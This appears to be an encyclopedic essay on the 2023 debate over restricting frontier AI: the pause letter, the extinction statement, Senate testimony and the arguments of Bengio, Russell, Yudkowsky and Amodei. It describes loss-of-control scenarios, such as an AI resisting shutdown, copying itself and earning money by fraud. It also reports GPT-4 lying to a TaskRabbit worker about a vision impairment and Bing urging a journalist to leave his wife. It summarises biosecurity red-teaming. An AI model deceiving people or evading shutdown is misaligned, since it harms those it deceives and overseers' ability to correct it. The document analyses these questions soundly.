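# Were frontier AI systems alarming enough to restrict? The 2023 debate over near-term AI risk, and what happened next

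## The 2023 dispute over pausing AI: what was asked and by whom

In 2023 researchers, company leaders and politicians argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) had become dangerous enough to restrict immediately. The argument grew quickly after the San Francisco company OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March. By the end of the month more than a thousand people had signed an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no laboratory announced such a pause. In May the heads of several leading laboratories signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met in England and agreed on a common description of the danger.

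### GPT-4

GPT-4 is a large language model that accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then adjusted its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, around the 90th percentile, while the earlier GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. On a semifinal paper of the US biology olympiad, GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile, up from roughly the 32nd for GPT-3.5. It did poorly on some other tests, solving 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode, and it still made up facts.

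The bar result drew the most publicity, but the reported percentile was too high. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a later check, found that the percentile holds only for the February sittings, when most candidates are retaking an exam they failed. The same score falls near the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and near the 48th among people who passed. GPT-4 still did far better than GPT-3.5, which scored near the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

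Two other facts about GPT-4's release fed the dispute. First, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, methods and training compute (the amount of computation used to train it), citing competition and safety. Second, OpenAI could predict only some of the results of training. Its engineers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where L is a model's error in predicting text, C is compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error, but OpenAI conceded that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. A company could therefore know how well its next model would predict text without knowing what new things the model could do. Companies were also hurrying, and *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) described the launch as the latest move in a heated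 contest among technology firms.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, dated its open letter 22 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later, when it had over 1,100 signatures. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Most signatories first saw the letter when the institute invited them to sign. A copy leaked early, and some people maliciously added names that did not belong on it.

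In the letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories started from the premise that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They then posed four questions:

- whether to let machines fill information channels with propaganda and untruth;
- whether to automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones";
- whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us";
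- whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

The institute's letter listed both propaganda, which chatbots of early 2023 could already write, and the replacement of humanity, which no system of the time could bring about. As a result, people with quite different fears could sign it, and critics could choose which risk to attack. The first work in the letter's references is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly rejected the letter within days.

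The letter's demand was narrower than the questions it raised. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. The signatories quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training and an agreed limit on the growth of compute might become important "at some point", and replied that this point had come.

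Nobody had an exact measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute as a proxy and applying the pause above a threshold, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute and the letter contained no number. Six months was also short, about as long as OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4 before release, according to its chief executive in Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. The institute accepted that the coordination it wanted would take longer, and hoped the pause would help build the political will for it. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments drew up rules for resuming them.

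During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase borrows the standard that prosecutors must meet in criminal trials, and it would require developers to show that a system was safe before building it. In a footnote, the institute cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That test is weaker because it concerns how large a risk may be, and a developer could meet it while leaving plenty of doubt.

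The letter also contains a list of measures for governments to develop alongside the pause:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and records of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
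- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Most of the people who could have carried out the pause did not sign. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted the absence of the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

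### From the letter to the summit

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, announced that he had left Google. He wrote that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which in his view had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) lists his worries as convincing fakes, bad actors, lost jobs and machines smarter than people. He had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed that. People took his change of mind seriously because of who he was, though it was based on his judgement about the pace of progress and not on any accident or experiment.

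The US Senate held a hearing on 16 May. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which a voice-cloning program imitated him reading words written by ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong", and suggested licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry's methods, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before their release and a cabinet-level agency to oversee the field. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead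 with us to regulate them". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, testified at a further hearing in July.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would show how many experts shared that concern.

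This time the laboratory leaders Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed. Other signatories included Hinton and Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Bill Gates; the congressman Ted Lieu; professors at Chinese universities; and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories on the first day and quoted Bender's response that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract from data theft, energy use and bias.

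The sentence does not commit its signatories to any measure, which helps explain how a chief executive who had not joined the call for a pause could sign it. It is not about GPT-4 either. In its press release, the centre said the danger lay in "advanced, future AI systems". The list of names is therefore good evidence that many leading researchers took extinction seriously, but it does little to show that they wanted to halt training in 2023.

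Governments discussed the subject at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the United States and China joined, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. The participating countries promised research and cooperation but did not agree to a pause. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the summit commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament.

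### Kinds of harm

Much of the dispute was about which dangers deserved attention. A *frontier AI system* is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time; in early 2023, that meant GPT-4. *Near-term risk* is the risk of harm from systems that exist now or will probably arrive within about three years. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Present harms* are harms that AI systems are already causing. In March 2023, a Semafor writer pointed to poor working conditions for people who label training data, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and the use of artists' work to train image generators.

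These categories overlap. "Near-term" describes when a harm comes and "existential" describes how bad it is, so someone who in 2023 expected uncontrollable AI by 2026 feared a near-term existential risk. Disinformation was already a harm in 2023 and was also forecast to become a much larger one.

Harms also differ in cause. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal uses a model to write code for an attack on a hospital's computers. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The distinction matters for policy because keeping a model away from criminals reduces misuse but does not prevent loss of control.

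### Kinds of restriction

The proposals of 2023 ran from labels on a product to a halt with no end date. The table puts the mildest first.

| Restriction | What it would mean | Who argued for it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish test results and known weaknesses, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Blumenthal, Montgomery |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm that their systems cause | Blumenthal, the Future of Life Institute |
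| Testing before release | Independent experts examine a model before the public can use it | Marcus |
| Licensing | A developer needs official permission to train or release models above some threshold | Altman |
| Pause | Developers stop training more capable models for a fixed time; if a government imposes the halt, it is a moratorium | The Future of Life Institute |
| Indefinite ban | Training stops with no end date | Eliezer Yudkowsky |

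Disclosure and liability rules leave a company free to train what it likes and change only what it must reveal or pay for afterwards. Testing can delay a product, or keep it off the market if the tester can refuse approval. Licensing can also restrict training, and its strictness depends on the threshold, since only a high threshold would limit it to a handful of companies and spare university laboratories. Montgomery's precision regulation does not fit neatly on this scale, because its rules would depend on how people use AI. Blumenthal likewise raised the possibility of banning particular uses, such as some commercial invasions of privacy, which is a much smaller step than banning the training of a model.

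Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, went furthest, arguing in an essay for *TIME* that enforcing a halt might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A milder proposal for an open-ended ban came in 2025, in a Future of Life Institute statement that more than 134,000 people have signed. It would prohibit developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Many participants wanted several measures together; the pause letter, for example, includes liability, auditing and a halt. Congress enacted none of these measures in 2023.

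### Four positions

Yudkowsky and others who feared loss of control wanted immediate restrictions, because a system more capable than its makers might be impossible to correct after the first serious mistake. Amodei and others expected misuse and upheaval within a few years, and wanted safeguards in place before models made either possible. Bender, Gebru and like-minded researchers wanted governments to regulate the harms already happening, and thought talk of extinction helped the companies responsible for them. Sceptics thought the alarm was overstated and a pause was the wrong remedy. They argued that stopping AI would give up real benefits to avert a takeover for which, a Semafor writer said, there was no "specific evidence".

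Some people belonged to more than one camp. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the risk in the pause letter "speculative, futuristic", as a sceptic would, and also complained that it drew attention away from real problems.

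## Restrict now because humans could lose control of AI

People who wanted restrictions because they feared losing control of AI were mostly worried about the models that would follow GPT-4. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained why he had signed the pause letter, but wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous. He also conceded in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that AI systems dangerous enough to escape human control did not yet exist. Supporters of restrictions wanted to act in 2023 because they thought people could do little if a later model went wrong.

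Yudkowsky made that case in TIME on 29 March 2023. Bengio made it to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. AI capabilities are rising faster than experts expected, and systems more capable than people may be only years away.
2. Nobody can reliably specify what such a system should aim at, or check what it does aim at.
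3. People would struggle to correct or switch off a system more capable than themselves.
4. The failure could be permanent.
5. Developers should therefore have to show that a system is safe before they build or release it.

The last step is a judgement about policy, and someone could accept everything before it and still reject it.

### Faster progress than expected

Bengio had once expected human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks, to take between a few decades and a century. He shortened this to between a few years and a couple of decades in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), and gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He changed his mind because AI had improved so much when developers added data and computing power to methods that were not revolutionary. He also expected machines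 to overtake people soon after matching them, because many copies of a program can pool what each one learns and read more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes.

The dates were extrapolations from the unexpected progress already observed, and the two professors disagreed about how much was still missing. Bengio thought that models lacked some aspects of reasoning but that researchers could be close to supplying them. Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, doubted that more data and computing power would be enough and believed that several conceptual breakthroughs were still to come. The language models of the time had no lasting memory, could not deliberate at length before answering and made mistakes in long addition. Later models largely overcame the last two limits.

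Russell wanted restrictions anyway, because nobody could say when the breakthroughs would arrive. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that something is far off, but experts who predict an early breakthrough can be wrong too.

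### Goals that nobody can specify or check

The *alignment problem* is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Bengio compared it to writing a contract. A company cannot list every circumstance in advance, so a contractor can follow the letter of the agreement while defeating its purpose. A contractor who understands the purpose but has no reason to serve it can still do this, and a more capable contractor will find more loopholes.

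Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. His main example was social media, where companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks. He said the algorithms learned to manipulate users into more predictable habits. He acknowledged that the support for this came from theory and simulations, because the companies had not given researchers the access needed for large experiments.

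Language models seemed worse to Russell because nobody writes a goal into them. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or court someone. A model might learn those goals too, and something said in a conversation might trigger one. As an example, Russell cited a February 2023 conversation between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a pre-release version of GPT-4. The chatbot produced pages of declarations of love and told Roose to leave his wife, although he kept trying to change the subject.

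The transcript is good evidence that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it could not predict, but weak evidence that the model had a goal, because a program that merely continued a romantic dialogue might have produced much the same text. Russell wrote only that language models "may be" forming objectives. His claim that nobody could find out whether they were was better supported, since the models' inner workings remained largely a mystery despite hundreds of papers on the subject.

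Testing from the outside also had limits. Russell's research group had found that, by playing in an unusual but legal style, an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. A system can therefore pass every ordinary test and still fail badly in a situation its developers never tried. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because a system that looks superhuman may have weaknesses people can exploit.

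### Why correction might fail

A machine cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system might therefore act to prevent a shutdown even if nobody programmed it to survive. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and influence. AI safety researchers call such aims *instrumental goals* because they are means to many different ends. Bengio told the senators that a conflict over the off switch could emerge "in as little as a few years".

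To illustrate how a computer program might resist human control, Bengio asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman system with an internet connection and a bank account to copy itself to other machines, earn money through fraud or trading, and pay people to do things for it. He argued that safety requires a guarantee that such a system would fail, and that nobody could give one, though he did not show that it would succeed. Unplugging it might not work if copies existed elsewhere, or if people who depended on its services resisted the shutdown.

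Yudkowsky was much more certain. He compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He noted that laboratories already made proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, which might give an AI confined to computers a way to act in the physical world.

This step was almost entirely theory in 2023. The closest evidence was Auto-GPT, software that let a chatbot carry out a series of actions online without waiting for a person. It confirmed that people would readily turn a chatbot into an agent. But Amodei, the third witness at the July hearing, said such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

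One objection is that safe AI systems could help people fight a dangerous one. Bengio agreed that a large and varied set of safe systems of similar ability would help. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which one developer finds an improvement that puts its system far ahead of anything that could be used against it. He wrote that society would have a chance to adapt if progress were slow enough.

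### How likely the chain is

Yudkowsky and Bengio drew conclusions of very different strength from similar premises. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the death of everyone on Earth was "the obvious thing that would happen". He thought survival possible in principle, but only with preparation and scientific insight that did not exist. Bengio claimed only that a catastrophic system *could* be built, and offered a way to estimate the risk. He asked experts to give probabilities for four statements, all on the assumption that governments introduced no relevant new rules:

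- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford;
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal;
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

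The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. B is misuse, so the total covers more than accidental loss of control. Putting all four probabilities at 50% gives a risk of about 19%, while putting A, B and C at 10% and the chance that existing defences work at 90% gives about 0.2%. Two people can use the formula to find where they disagree, but it could not settle the debate in 2023 because nobody had measured any of the four probabilities.

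### Why they would not wait for proof

Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that they could not do so with superhuman AI because nobody would survive the first critical mistake. Bengio argued, less starkly, that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there might be only a few chances to get it right.

They also doubted that a clear warning would come in time. Yudkowsky said a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. He noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current state, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Bengio worried most about the possibility of human-level AI within five years, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer than that to prepare. Russell told Henshall in an interview that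 general-purpose AI now seemed "much more likely" to arrive before a way to make it safe.

These are reasons to prepare early, but the case for a ban on building also depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to build powerful systems only once they had well-justified confidence in the results, and to have more confidence for systems with larger potential effects. Russell compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, whose makers must all meet safety criteria before they sell anything. He wrote "so be it" if AI companies could not meet such criteria.

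Russell acknowledged a weak point in the comparison, which is that nuclear engineers can calculate risks. As he recalled, they once had to show that a design would suffer a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and the standard later rose to once in 10 million. For AI, nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threatened humanity. Requiring proof of safety when no accepted method of proof exists amounts to a ban. Yudkowsky embraced that result, saying that even the standards for an ordinary road bridge would close the whole field "tomorrow".

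The argument therefore depends heavily on requiring builders to prove their systems are safe. If critics must first prove the danger, the same ignorance about AI systems becomes a reason to let developers carry on. A Semafor writer took roughly this position, saying the theory of an AI takeover relied on little more than the idea that breakthroughs were coming quickly and "we will eventually get there". Bengio replied to this kind of objection by separating "unlikely" from "uncertain". He argued that when a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, people should work out the details instead of dismissing it. That is a strong argument for research, but by itself a weaker one for stopping anyone's work.

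### Present harms as symptoms

Bengio and Russell both discussed bias and disinformation, and Russell also discussed job losses. Yudkowsky's essay discusses none of these. Bengio and Russell wanted governments to act on present harms, but they also used those harms as evidence about whether AI can be controlled. Bengio described a chatbot that insults its user, and a vision system that recognises Black faces less well than others, as early cases of misalignment. Russell cited ChatGPT's false accusations against real people, including a claim that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. If a company cannot stop its chatbot from inventing crimes, there is little reason to trust its assurances about a far more capable system.

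This is fair evidence that developers could not reliably specify or check what their products did, but much weaker evidence that a system would resist correction. A face recognition system trained on unrepresentative data does not prevent its makers from retraining it, and Microsoft curbed the Bing chatbot by limiting conversations to five prompts.

Bengio argued that concern about extinction did not have to compete with concern about present harms. He wrote that people do not ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts, and that the same audits and oversight would help with both kinds of AI risk. His own emphasis shifted during 2023. When he defended the pause letter, he stressed misuse and called shorter-term risks "much more tangible". In his July testimony, loss of control was a central concern.

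### Six months, licences or an indefinite halt

Russell supported the six-month pause to give slow-moving governments time to catch up. In remarks published by the World Economic Forum, he said of the technology, "We haven't developed the regulation to go along with it". He argued in a newspaper article, summarised in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), that governments would have to step in if companies refused to see the risks. Bengio saw only a slim hope that the letter calling for the pause would slow the companies down, but he wanted to start a public discussion. By July Senator Blumenthal was telling the witnesses that he did not think a pause would happen, and Russell and Bengio concentrated on permanent rules.

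Bengio's proposals included licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, independent audits, and criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. He suggested strict rules or bans on training methods that might give a system goals of its own, until there was clear evidence that the methods were safe. He told the senators that good regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but did not explain the figure. Since some people would break the rules, he also wanted secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences.

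Russell's most distinctive proposal was compulsory recall. A company would have to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped terrorists make biological weapons. Every system would also need a working off switch. A regulator could enforce such rules without first solving the alignment problem, and the threat of losing a product would push companies to understand what they were selling. But a recall comes after a violation, so it would be too late for anyone killed by the first one. Russell accepted that these requirements were necessary but not sufficient. To stop people who ignored the law, he suggested hardware that would run only software that came with a proof of its safety.

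Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he did not sign the letter because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, did sign. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would shut down the large computer clusters, track every sale of the specialised chips and cap the computing power used in training. They would lower the cap over time because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

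The airstrikes he had in mind would hit data centres in countries outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Two days after publication he added that he had not suggested using nuclear weapons first and that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

These demands follow from different estimates of the danger and the time needed to deal with it. If failure is nearly certain and a solution is decades away, a six-month pause achieves almost nothing. Bengio and Russell were less sure of disaster and thought researchers could eventually build safe systems, so they saw considerable value in more time and enforceable rules. The Future of Life Institute later dropped the fixed period. Five Nobel laureates were among those who signed its 2025 call for an open-ended ban on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

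## Restrict now because misuse and upheaval are a few years away

Many people who wanted restrictions in 2023 worried more about people misusing AI than about machines escaping control. They expected criminals, terrorists and propagandists to do serious damage with AI within a few years, and doubted that laws and institutions could change fast enough to cope. Anthropic's Amodei made this argument in detail at the same July hearing as Bengio and Russell.

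### Amodei's three groups of risk

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped the risks by when he expected them:

- Short-term risks already existed or were about to appear. They included bias, factual errors, misinformation and problems with privacy and copyright.
- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years. AI systems might become so good at science and engineering that people could use them for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. The same skills could shift the balance of power between countries.
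- Long-term risks would come as systems acted more independently. They ranged from catastrophic mistakes to a threat to humanity as a whole.

Job losses would probably take a different form in each period, so they did not fit into one group. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, where he saw "an alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing. He thought the long-term risks were at least potentially real but too abstract to tackle directly, and that governments could practise for them by dealing with nearer ones.

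He also said he was building a technology he considered so dangerous because its benefits could be enormous, because adversaries would take the lead if the United States gave it up, and because researchers often needed powerful models to develop good safeguards. All three reasons favor the interests of a company that sells AI models, so his evidence deserves a close look.

### The missing steps in a biological attack

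Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei told the senators that this helped keep the public safe, and Anthropic had tried to find out whether a language model could supply that knowledge. According to *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model and tried to get around its safeguards. This kind of adversarial testing is called *red teaming*. The experts used a private version of the model without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

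The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas studied, and larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some tasks possible for the first time. It called both effects "likely small today" but expected them to grow. Amodei said that current systems filled in some of the missing steps "incompletely and unreliably", and that extrapolation suggested a substantial risk they would fill in all of them within two to three years. He told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

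This was better evidence than a thought experiment, because experts had questioned a real model. But Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, so outsiders could not check its conclusion. The company's list of experiments still to run included measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. That difference, called *uplift*, matters most here. When Anthropic later ran a small study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, novices got some uplift, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

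Amodei's forecast also applied only if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. Anthropic had already retrained its public model to refuse more harmful requests and added filters. A few years without an attack would therefore not prove him wrong, since the safeguards might have worked or nobody might have tried. A fairer test is how much a model can help a novice when its safeguards are off.

### What the growth figures imply

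Amodei based his extrapolation on the speed of AI progress. He told the senators that the "power or intelligence" of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The table multiplies his growth rates together.

| | Slowest growth | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2 times | 5 times |
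| Speed of chips, per year | 1.4 times (doubling every two years) | 2 times |
| Algorithms, per year | 2 times | 2 times |
| Product after one year | 5.7 times | 20 times |
| Product after two years | 32 times | 400 times |
| Product after three years | 181 times | 8,000 times |

The product would therefore grow by a factor of 32 to 8,000 over the two to three years he was talking about. The range is wide because differences in yearly rates compound.

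Despite Amodei's wording, this product measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4, L(C) = aC^b + c, shows the difference. If C is Amodei's product and b is, for illustration, −0.05, a 32-fold increase in C removes about 16% of the error that compute can remove, and an 8,000-fold increase removes about 36%. Practical abilities can still grow quickly. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) noted in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that this length had grown exponentially since 2019, alongside compute.

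It is harder to calculate how much harm would follow from greater ability. Anthropic pointed out that an attacker often needs many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a plan needs ten, and the model's errors are independent. If the model gets each piece right 80% of the time, it will get all ten right about 11% of the time. At 95% accuracy, that rises to about 60%. A modest improvement could turn a nearly useless assistant into a dangerous one, which supports Amodei's concern. But an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and luck in avoiding the police, and a larger training run supplies none of these. The multiplier was a good reason to expect much more capable models soon, but the senators could not use it to predict the number of attacks.

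Amodei's figures have held up well as a forecast of speed. *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, three times his estimate. The two rates multiply to about 15-fold a year, which is within his range, although the first covers chips sold to the whole industry, not those used for one model. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had recently risen almost twice as fast as in the two years before.

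### Secure the chips, test the models

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted strict cybersecurity rules for developers, including his own company, because a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards. He aimed to keep AI from bad actors while preserving the American lead, which would give the United States time to impose demanding rules on its own companies. He warned that moving chip factories to the United States might take five to seven years, and he expected the biological danger sooner than that. Anthropic has kept this priority. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

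Amodei's second recommendation was mandatory testing. Developers would test models at regular points during training and again before release, and could not release a model that failed. The tests would cover biological, cyber and radiological dangers first, but could also cover bias, misinformation and a system's ability to escape control. Amodei acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He did not ask for a pause, and under his plan a company that could show its model was safe could carry on.

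The tests themselves were the weak point. Amodei said the science of testing AI was at an early stage and that developers could not easily discover everything a model would do without releasing it widely. A tester might also ask the wrong questions and pass a dangerous model. His third recommendation was therefore public funding for better measurement, and he agreed that regulators should be able to recall a model if a test turned out to be wrong.

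A developer cannot recall an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amodei thought the open models released by mid-2023 posed limited risks, but he was very worried about larger ones because developers cannot monitor their use or cut off a user. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months.

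Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a similar case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same month. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a widely available model, and models can spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, registration of advanced projects and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They conceded that existing models did not yet seem to pose severe risks to public safety, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation could. That assumption is easier to defend as a basis for reporting and testing than for a ban, because those requirements would do much less harm if it were wrong.

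### Five disasters named in May 2023

Other experts expected a broader set of harms. Axios' *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes*, published just after Hinton left Google, collected the fears that developers, researchers and regulators considered most plausible. Amodei's biggest near-term worry at the time was a massive expansion of cyberattacks. The experts gave no dates or amounts, so the last column gives examples of evidence that would support each forecast.

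| Forecast | What the experts feared | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Chatbots write working malicious code, so attacks become larger, more frequent and more varied | A rise in successful attacks or losses that investigators can trace to AI |
| Scams | Criminals use personal details and cloned voices to pose as friends or relatives | Higher losses from fraud that uses such methods |
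| Disinformation | People can no longer separate fact from fiction | Measurable changes in what people believe or how they vote |
| Surveillance | Companies and governments track people and predict their behaviour on a mass scale | New monitoring that was impractical without AI |
| Strongmen | Autocrats use mass data to defuse public anger without democratic debate | Governments that suppress opposition more effectively because of AI |

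AI-assisted scams and disinformation had already begun, so those forecasts were about scale. The last two forecasts are the hardest to check. China was already using AI to target its Uyghur minority, so a researcher would have to show how much newer systems worsened repression.

### Marcus on elections and mediocre AI

Gary Marcus, who had called for a cabinet-level AI agency, worried in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". He told Fortune (2023) that the new tools would be especially useful to a state such as Russia, whose propaganda aims to overwhelm people with falsehoods more than to persuade them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution replied that people had already written so much misinformation in recent elections that AI might make no noticeable difference.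 Marcus was right to worry if a shortage of falsehoods had been holding propagandists back, but extra text would do little if the limit was voters' attention or willingness to believe.

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus warned of "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that many people use and that have access to other software. He did not think language models would lead to superintelligence, but he argued that power matters more than intelligence, since one fool with nuclear codes could do more damage than a genius without them. One of his examples was an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that screens out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, as Robert Wright describes in Nonzero's *OK, it’s time to freak out about AI*. The testers had set the task, so the episode is better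 evidence that a fraudster could use GPT-4 than that the model had plans of its own.

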